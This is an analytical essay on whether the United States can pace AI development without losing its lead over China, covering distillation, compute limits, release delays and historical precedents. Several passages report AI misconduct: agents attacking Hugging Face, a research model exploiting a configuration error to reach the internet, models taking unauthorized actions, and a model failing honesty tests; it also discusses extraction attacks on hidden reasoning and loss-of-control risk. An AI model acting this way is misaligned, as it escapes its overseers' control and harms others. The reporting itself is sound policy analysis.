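ChinaTalk estimates that China, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draft. The estimate starts from the Institute for Progress's calculation that distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap, and adds a little for the other channels. It supports the view that d is well above zero but doesn't give a value for d. Drafting can halve the gap without supplying half of each month's progress, so d need not be 0.5.

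Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other developers' models. According to Hindustan Times, he acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. An executive has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is good evidence that distillation speeds followers up. However, it concerns only one company and doesn't show how large the effect is. Zhang's motives are also uncertain, since AI Under Heaven mentions a report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

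Others think distillation mattered less. Moonshot attributes the improvements in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot would have reason to deny copying whether or not it happened. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has no such interest, and in ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* she also attributes much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Both explanations can be partly true, because a laboratory needs skilled people and a lot of compute to make use of what it distils.

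### What the countermeasures change

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards mostly protect the reasoning Claude writes before an answer, because distillers value it more than the answer. Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans, limits or charges persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may lose 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result.

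*Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how OpenAI tested its own defences with automated attackers that tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the newer defences.

These are large effects, but each company measured its own, and neither measured how much capability a follower can still copy. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies, where some sellers also offer their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models trained on these reconstructions improve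 greatly. Agentic coding is especially hard to protect. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a developer's machine, the developer can see the action even if the reasoning stays hidden. A follower can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

If the safeguards hold, the lead grows, because followers lose a source of progress, but d falls, because the progress they still make no longer depends on the leader. Suppose drafting ended altogether and the lead eventually rose to 13 months. Half speed would then use it up in 26 months, almost the same as the 28 months that a seven-month lead lasts when d is 0.5. But if the country slowed to half speed after drafting had stopped and while the lead was still seven months, the lead would last only 14 months. Tom's Hardware's projected gap of nine months would last 18. So a country that wants both to cut followers off and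 to slow down does better to cut them off first and let the lead grow before slowing down.

Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may regret closing off access, since a follower that relies on copying might not overtake a leader that slows down. That is a real drawback of the safeguards. But distillation also spreads dangerous abilities to models with weaker protections, so it would be strange to preserve it for the sake of a slowdown that might never happen.

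### Limits on inputs and delays before release

ChinaTalk compares two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits laboratories' inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, laboratories keep building at full speed but hold each new model back longer for testing before release. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would use up a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

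A limit on compute uses up less of the lead than one might expect because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. If American laboratories gave up half of their research compute, their 16-fold advantage would fall to eightfold. Losing that one doubling would take 3.25 months off the lead that compute alone would produce, on the Institute for Progress's figures. If rivals kept closing about half of that lead through distillation, the actual loss would be nearer 1.6 months. In Gan's model of an AI takeoff, a period of very rapid progress, halving research compute similarly stretches 18 months to only about 22.

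How much of the lead a compute limit uses up also depends on the form of the limit. Giving up half of one's compute shortens the lead by a fixed amount, provided the remaining half keeps growing as fast as the rival's, whereas freezing compute at its present level keeps shortening it. If Chinese compute kept doubling every seven months, as the world's total has, a freeze would shorten the lead by 3.25 months every seven months, close to the effect of running at half speed in the simple formula.

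These estimates depend on how compute is converted into time, and the conversions differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper end, giving up half of the compute could use up an entire seven-month lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion about input limits is therefore plausible, but less certain than its conclusion about release delays.

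Delaying a release works differently because laboratories can learn only from models they can access. While an American company holds a model back, its own research continues, so s stays at 1 in the formula and the company loses none of its lead. Followers, however, have fewer new models to distil. ChinaTalk suggests that if drafting is worth about six months of progress to China, an extra six-month hold might deprive Chinese laboratories of roughly six months of new material and leave the balance about the same. This probably overstates the effect of a short delay, because a laboratory seven months behind the best public model can keep learning from that model for some time before it needs the next one.

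ChinaTalk estimates the true American lead at about nine months, of which seven are publicly visible and two are hidden in unreleased models. If Chinese releases kept their pace, holding American models back from release for another six months would at first cut the visible lead to about one month, while the true lead stayed at nine. Politicians argue from public scores, so they could wrongly conclude that the policy had given up most of the lead.

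But release delays do little about the dangers inside a laboratory. ChinaTalk does not count them as pacing, because capabilities still grow as fast as before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on unreleased models, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else could concentrate power in that company. A government could combine a delay with limits on research compute, as ChinaTalk suggests. The delay would weaken drafting, and the limits would slow the risky work.

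### Forethought's case that pacing is affordable

In an essay for the research organization Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing AI development is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it without losing its lead. By pacing he means something like capping the compute that laboratories use for research while letting them keep deploying the AI they already have. He thinks the United States can do this because its main advantage is the compute it has accumulated over years, which matters more than being a few months ahead in research.

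Having more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but some experiments can't start until others have finished. Parrack therefore estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, if their AI systems were equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed does grow roughly with the square root of compute, the American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with 29% of its compute. If it instead used 57%, twice the counterpart's total, it would advance about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left for safety, security and deployment.

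His figures also provide a rough check on d. A laboratory that takes 1.9 times as long as the leader when working alone would make about 53% of the leader's progress. Chinese models have not been falling further behind, so the other 47% must come from somewhere else. Drafting is the obvious candidate, although greater efficiency would also fit. The resulting estimate of 0.47 is close to the 0.5 used above, but the starting figure is so rough that the agreement may be luck.

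Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace would have avoided these setbacks, the time saved would offset part of the slowdown. This is possible, but the evidence comes mostly from one company in one year, and some of the failures might have happened at any speed.

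If the research advantage disappeared, the United States would still have the advantage in deployment that RAND and Parrack both stress. Parrack calculates that if China devoted half of its compute to research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. If four laboratories each matched it separately, the ratio would still be 14. But the argument applies only if the two countries' AI systems are about equally good. Many weaker systems might not make up for a rival's much better ones, especially in cyber operations, where one skilled attacker can succeed when many ordinary ones fail.

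Parrack lists three objections to his argument. The first is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs apart. Both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, which is one reason AI Futures Project expects even a fivefold advantage to yield a lead of only three to six months. If pooling doubled the compute of the largest Chinese laboratory, the American advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1.75 and the difference in speed from 1.9 to about 1.3. But China would need to pool 3.5 times as much compute as that laboratory has to eliminate the advantage, and it may not have that much to pool. Hindustan Times reports that each of the American technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. The smaller Chinese laboratories would add little, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute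 in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI.

The second objection, that export controls might fail during the slowdown, is more serious because much of the American advantage depends on them. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, citing Institute for Progress figures, reports that remote access to chips abroad accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips for another fifth. But the Commerce Department recently tightened the controls with a rule, effective November 19, 2026, that restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the company's major releases, now roughly six months apart, could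 come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

It isn't clear how long this will last. Paul Triolo, a consultant VOA interviewed, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the American lead will shrink whether or not the United States slows down, but less of it will remain if a slowdown has already used up part of it. A government can reduce this risk by making the slowdown conditional on the controls and speeding up if they begin to fail.

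The third objection is that the United States might lose the lead by accident. It could plan to use five months of a seven-month lead and discover too late that the lead was only four months. Keeping a reserve helps, and so does the compute advantage, because American laboratories could return to full speed and the country could run more AI systems while they caught up. But neither protects the United States if falling behind for a few months is enough to lose the lead permanently.

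### When to spend the lead

If a country can slow down for only a limited time without losing its lead, it also has to choose when to do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, describes a proposal called the surgical pause, in which developers would continue until just before AI becomes dangerous and then stop for slightly less time than their lead. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would pause for just under two years. Safety researchers could use that time to study the most advanced systems, and no rival would overtake the West.

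The proposal makes sense in principle, but it requires knowing how long the lead is and when danger is close. Evidence from late 2026 shows how hard it is to know when danger is close. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

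OpenAI's figures look less alarming. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concludes that people are still central to the work. According to IFP, Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August. These findings can be reconciled with METR's, because METR looked at unreleased models, which Epoch cannot test, and agents can speed up research well before they can do it alone. But anyone relying on public scores would notice approaching danger months late, which is a long delay when the lead is seven months.

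Acceleration also changes how much of the lead a slowdown uses up. If METR is right, halving Anthropic's speed would return it to about its 2024 and 2025 pace. A follower that had not accelerated would then gain nothing on it, but one that had also accelerated, by copying or by using its own AI systems to do research, would close the gap twice as fast as before. A lead measured in months of past progress is therefore a poor guide to how long a slowdown can last once AI systems do much of the research.

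A lead saved for later can be lost through theft or a breakthrough elsewhere before anyone uses it. There is also a constant temptation to postpone the decision to use it, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. IFP proposes that officials decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. This would make postponement harder, but someone would still have to measure whether a company had reached the threshold, and the best evidence is inside the company.

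A pause may also be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of gradual progress. While laboratories stop training stronger models, chipmakers keep making more and better chips, and laboratories can use all of this extra capacity, known as a compute overhang, once the pause ends. Safety researchers then have less chance to find problems in weaker systems before stronger ones appear.

One can estimate the size of the jump from the figures above. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, laboratories would have about 1.8 times as much after a six-month pause. At 3.25 months of progress per doubling, that increase would add nearly three months. The jump would therefore recover part of the lead lost during the pause, but it would also make the next models harder to study.

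The overhang of 2026 differs from the one that critics of the 2023 letter had in mind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth to resources that existed before ChatGPT, such as factories that could switch to making AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown a thousandfold, and chips are now scarce. Amazon doesn't expect to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. During a pause in training, companies would therefore use most of the freed chips to serve customers. They could move many of them back to training when the pause ended, though, so scarcity makes a jump less likely but doesn't prevent it.

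Lifting the limit gradually would make the jump smaller, but rivals may not leave time for that. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that as other countries caught up, political pressure would build to end the pause quickly. A government that wants to lift the limit gradually therefore has to begin while it still has a lead.

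## Judging whether a lost lead could be regained

A slowdown that used up the whole lead could still do no lasting damage if the developer or country that fell behind could catch up. Among American companies, the top place changed hands at least three times in the 14 months to November 2025, so a company that loses it can often get it back. The objection to restraint assumes that a lost lead can't be regained, and anyone who makes it has to explain what would stop this turnover.

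### What could make a lead last

The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, describes how it might work between two companies. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. But suppose Anthropic's AI could already do all of the research, including deciding what to try next. Thousands of copies could work around the clock, improving as they went, and get through several months' worth of research during that month.

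It is uncertain how close AI is to automating AI research. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR is that AI will do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. In one open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models improved on the starting result by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. Yet even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate. Laboratories could run short of data, or models could keep improving at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier work.

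Revenue could also make a lead last. The company with the best model wins the most customers and spends their money on compute to build the next model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that a laboratory with more chips finds more ways to use them efficiently, so that its advantage compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself".

So far investors have weakened this loop by paying for followers to catch up. Anthropic was worth about $20 billion in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and by November 2026 it had made some $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, but its commitments are only 1.2 times as large. (The two companies count revenue differently,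 and the commitments may cover different periods.) However, a follower that depends on outside money can catch up only while investors believe it will. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's investors have grown more worried about its finances, and that the company recently cut both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

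Rodriguez also expects a company that holds back to lose its best researchers to rivals. This can happen, but researchers also leave companies that they think are moving too fast. According to Transformer, some OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic because they were alarmed by OpenAI's pace. As AI takes over more of the research, a lead may also depend less on talent and more on compute.

A leader could also keep its place by blocking its rivals. A company can refuse others access to its models, and a state can deny them chips. Either could in principle use its AI to sabotage rivals. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. IFP considers a milder risk, that a company with much better models than everyone else would gain a large advantage in cyber operations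 or persuasion, but calls it speculative. More concretely, Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks.

### A lead in time and a lead in capability

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the follower reaching each level of capability eight months after the leader. If progress speeds up for the leader, it speeds up for the follower eight months later, so the gap in time stays at eight months. The gap in capability, however, depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is two doublings ahead and four times as capable, while doubling every month would put it eight doublings ahead and make it 256 times as capable.

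| Capability doubles every | Eight months ahead | Two months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Four months | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| Two months | 16 times | 2 times |
| One month | 256 times | 4 times |

According to IFP, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful or twice as dangerous, so these ratios show how quickly a gap can widen but not how much it would matter. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* argues that two countries only months apart are effectively tied, and that counting months distracts people from the rate of progress. An eight-month gap could well be a tie at the slowest rate in the table, but it would be enormous at the fastest.

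The same distinction helps explain Rodriguez's example. While OpenAI pauses for a month, Anthropic may do research that would take several months at today's pace. But if OpenAI has the same resources, it can do that research just as quickly once it reaches the same point, so it stays one calendar month behind. The gap in capability is much larger than a one-month pause would cause today, and it keeps growing as long as progress accelerates. When the leader's progress slows, the gap shrinks again because the follower is still progressing at the faster rate the leader had a month earlier.

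Acceleration alone therefore gives the leader only a temporary advantage, however large. To make it permanent, the leader must either have better inputs, such as more compute, or use the advantage to stop the follower.

Inputs can also favour the side that slowed down. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has enough extra compute to do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with equally good AI. If the American laboratory slowed until it was three months behind and then returned to full speed, it would gain 0.9 months of progress on its rival each month and catch up after about 3.3 months.

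Recursive self-improvement could put the Chinese laboratory much further ahead before the American one catches up. Catching up would still take 3.3 months, however steeply progress accelerates, as long as the American laboratory covers each stretch of the path 1.9 times as fast and nothing stops it. Suppose the Chinese laboratory is three months ahead and has just automated all its research, becoming ten times as fast. The American laboratory needs about 1.6 months to reach the same point, and in that time the Chinese one makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at its old pace. Measured at that pace, its lead grows from three months to as much as 16, which might be enough for it to stop the American laboratory from catching up.

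If two American companies have similar compute, neither can move much faster than the other at full speed. The one that paused would therefore stay behind by the length of its pause unless it had better ideas, copied its rival or benefited from its rival's mistakes. The lead changes hands frequently, which suggests that companies often catch up in these ways at today's pace. They might not catch up fast enough if AI were rapidly improving itself.

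### What patent races suggest

Economists have studied a similar problem in patent races, where companies compete for a prize that only the first inventor receives. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a small head start settles the outcome. In their simplest case, a company's chance of making the discovery rises with the experience it has gained, and each company can see what the other is doing. Because the leader keeps gaining experience too, the follower can't overtake it and always has the worse chance. If the prize isn't valuable enough to justify two companies competing, the follower expects to lose money by staying in, so it gives up at once, even if it is only slightly behind.

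This result no longer holds when the follower can leapfrog, or move from behind to become the favourite. The economists found two conditions that allow this. If companies learn about each other's work only after a delay, a follower can increase its effort and take the lead before the leader responds. If the project has several stages and luck affects how long each one takes, a follower can also get ahead because it may finish an intermediate stage first.

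In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races in which luck affects every step and both sides choose how hard to work. Both sides work harder as the gap narrows, but the leader works harder than the follower, so a lead tends to last. A follower that gets a few lucky breaks can still catch up.

AI development meets both conditions for leapfrogging, since laboratories keep their best models to themselves for months and research results are hard to predict. Followers also have less reason to give up, because they can earn a lot of money without being first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in one quarter while behind Anthropic in sales. Anthropic's own paper describes an ongoing contest, with no finish line after which one side has won.

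The comparison would become more worrying if the first developer to automate research could block everyone else, because AI would then resemble a patent race in which only the winner gets a prize. Even then, a government might not give up, because it would be racing to avoid domination and not just to make a profit. In the models, a leader that sees its followers' progress promptly can speed up before they leapfrog it, which suggests a way to protect a lead during a slowdown.

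### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic thinks a country could make a lead last. In a May 2026 paper, it argued that if the United States and its allies act soon, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. They would have to stop Chinese laboratories from smuggling in American chips or using them in data centres abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and restrict distillation. Anthropic also wants the United States to promote exports of American AI so that other countries build on it.

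In the first of the paper's two scenarios, governments close the loopholes and keep the controls tight. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is widening, so China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Talented researchers and allied countries gather around the leader, strengthening it further. In the second scenario, governments leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China uses them more quickly in its economy and armed forces. It also sells cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world.

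The size of the lead in the first scenario is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which implies a lead of roughly 12 to 25 months. The Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute gives about 11 months. Both conversions assume that China can't make up the difference by copying, so chip controls alone would probably not be enough to produce such a lead. American laboratories already have a large compute advantage but are only about seven months ahead.

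"Lock in" is too strong, though. The lead would last only as long as the controls worked, and it could disappear quickly if they failed, as in the second scenario. China might also learn to make good chips in quantity. Anthropic sees little sign of this, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, so the forecast deserves some caution.

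Anthropic argues that a country short of chips has trouble keeping up in AI. Suppose China moved ahead while American laboratories held back. It would have a better model but far fewer chips, so if Anthropic is right, China's lead would be fragile unless it obtained more compute during the slowdown or used its lead to block American laboratories. A country that wants to be able to recover should therefore care more about keeping its compute advantage than about having the best model every month.

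### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google gave up an early lead in language models and later regained first place. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google, as Lawfare recounts. By 2021 Google had a capable conversational system, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public, partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google hurried out a competitor, Bard, the following March.

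Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT appeared. Google had also lost important people and recovered at least one of them, Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer. He left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Three years later, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology and bring him back.

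This case is good evidence that a company can regain the technical lead after more than two years, but Google was unusually well placed to do it. It had profits from search, its own AI chips and one of the largest research staffs in the world. It also kept building stronger models while it withheld its chatbots from the public, so its caution was closer to a release delay than to a pause in training. Even after Google regained the technical lead, ChatGPT still had more users than Gemini at the end of 2025.

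Anthropic had far fewer resources when it made a similar choice. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out first and became widely known, and Claude followed in March 2023. Four years after holding Claude back, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut on record and ended its first day of trading valued at about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

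Anthropic's case shows that a small company can also hold back a product for most of a year and still reach the top later. But people remember the case because Anthropic succeeded, and a laboratory that held back and then ran out of money would get much less attention. Anthropic also recovered by competing hard rather than by continuing to wait. Its restraint didn't keep powerful chatbots off the market, because OpenAI released one anyway. This supports the objection to acting alone, even though Anthropic's later success counts against the claim that a lost lead is lost for good.

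### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had slowed one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports.

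In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI also cancelled that launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

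OpenAI's standing hardly changed. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' combined index of many tests, according to *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On Epoch's index, Astra led Fable 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after cancelling its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the new model behind only Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra at coding.

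The effect on revenue is harder to judge. OpenAI's sales rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, which included both pauses, but then stopped growing. At the end of November its annualized revenue, a yearly rate based on subscriptions and recent usage, was $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times republished, that this was largely because of GPT-6.2's lacklustre debut. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that user feedback was mostly negative, and describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

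That explanation can't account for the whole period, because GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of it. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had no new version of its most advanced model to sell in October, so it probably lost some business. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, which may have reduced what customers spent. Even if caution caused the entire shortfall, OpenAI lost less than a fifth of the revenue rate it expected. This is serious for a company with its spending commitments, but it doesn't look like a permanent loss of position.

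OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had slowed down too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models took unauthorized actions. OpenAI's experience therefore shows that a leading company can stop some training for a few weeks and stay near the top when a rival does something similar. It doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had continued at full speed, or if OpenAI had stopped for six months.

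This is the case closest to recursive self-improvement. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. But people still directed that work, so we can learn little even from this case about how a pause would turn out if AI did all the research.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and its monopoly lasted just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had good physicists and a government willing to spend whatever the project needed, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies had also passed it the American plutonium design, which its first bomb closely copied.

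The United States kept building bombs during its nuclear monopoly, with no agreed restraint like the later moratorium on nuclear tests, and still lost the monopoly. This suggests that going faster doesn't secure a lead if a determined rival can steal the results. The United States still had around 200 bombs when the Soviet Union had tested one, so its lead in capability outlasted its monopoly. The gap was shorter for the next weapon. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States.

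The case also shows that a country can have a large military advantage and choose not to use it to block a rival and keep its lead. The United States had a weapon that could in principle have stopped its rival, and some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government never attacked. In the early years it had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked nuclear attack monstrous.

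There are two reasons not to rely on the Soviet Union's catch-up in nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI. First, an atomic bomb doesn't help design the next one, so the Soviet Union could work through the same steps without facing an opponent whose progress kept accelerating, as an AI leader's might. Second, blocking a nuclear rival meant killing huge numbers of people and risking a world war. A country far ahead in AI might be able to disable its rival's data centres remotely without killing anyone, and would then have much less reason to hold back.

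## Judging whether the new leader would be worse

Losing the lead permanently does harm only if the new leader is worse than the old one. It could be worse in two ways. It may be more likely to cause a catastrophe, because it tests its systems less or releases them sooner. Or it may keep control of its AI and use it for worse ends, such as repression or conquest. Amodei makes both claims about China in a single sentence, and people often treat them as one. But they need different evidence, and a leader's ends matter only if it can control its AI.

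### Carelessness and bad ends

Suppose a leader has a probability p of losing control of its most advanced AI. Call the harm from that C, and call the harm the leader would do with an AI it does control M. The expected harm from having this leader is

pC + (1 − p)M

A change of leader can change p and M, but it hardly changes C. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could harm people without being hostile to them. The harm could be a side effect of pursuing some other goal, for example if the system used up resources that people need. Such a system doesn't serve its builder, so it makes no difference whether the builder was a democracy or a dictatorship. C would be smaller for a careful company if its system kept some decent goals after escaping, but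 nobody can count on that.

The formula multiplies M by 1 − p, so a leader's values count for less the harder it is to keep control. If any developer has only an even chance of keeping control, a rival's values get half the weight they would have if control were certain. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then imagining it obeying the Chinese government. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei says that China could dominate democracies "even if" its projects avoid the alignment risks. But the weight of his argument depends on how likely they are to avoid those risks, which he doesn't say.

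How much less careful the rival is matters more than whether it is less careful. Suppose a careful leader has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. A change of leader adds two percentage points of risk if the rival's chance is 12%, and thirty if the rival's chance is 40%. Someone who says only that the rival is less careful could be describing either case.

### How much companies differ

Nobody can measure p directly, so people compare what companies publish, how their models behave in tests and how often something goes wrong.

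In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Scores use the US grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. The table compares them with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier. It also gives the 2026 grades for existential safety, which covers each company's strategy, monitoring and research for preventing the worst outcomes.

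| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
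| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar scores. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C, but its score changed by only 0.03. The scores therefore give little reason to expect a large change in risk if the lead passed from one company to the other. Losing the lead to xAI would be more worrying, because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

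Nationality is only a rough guide to how careful a company is. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade point. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice that, and xAI scores below two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and panelists called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". A leader with a D+ is probably safer than a rival with an F, but neither has shown that it can control what it is building. The index also rewards disclosure, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT also grade companies, but only on what they disclose, including information about training data and computing power. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that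 IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in the middle.

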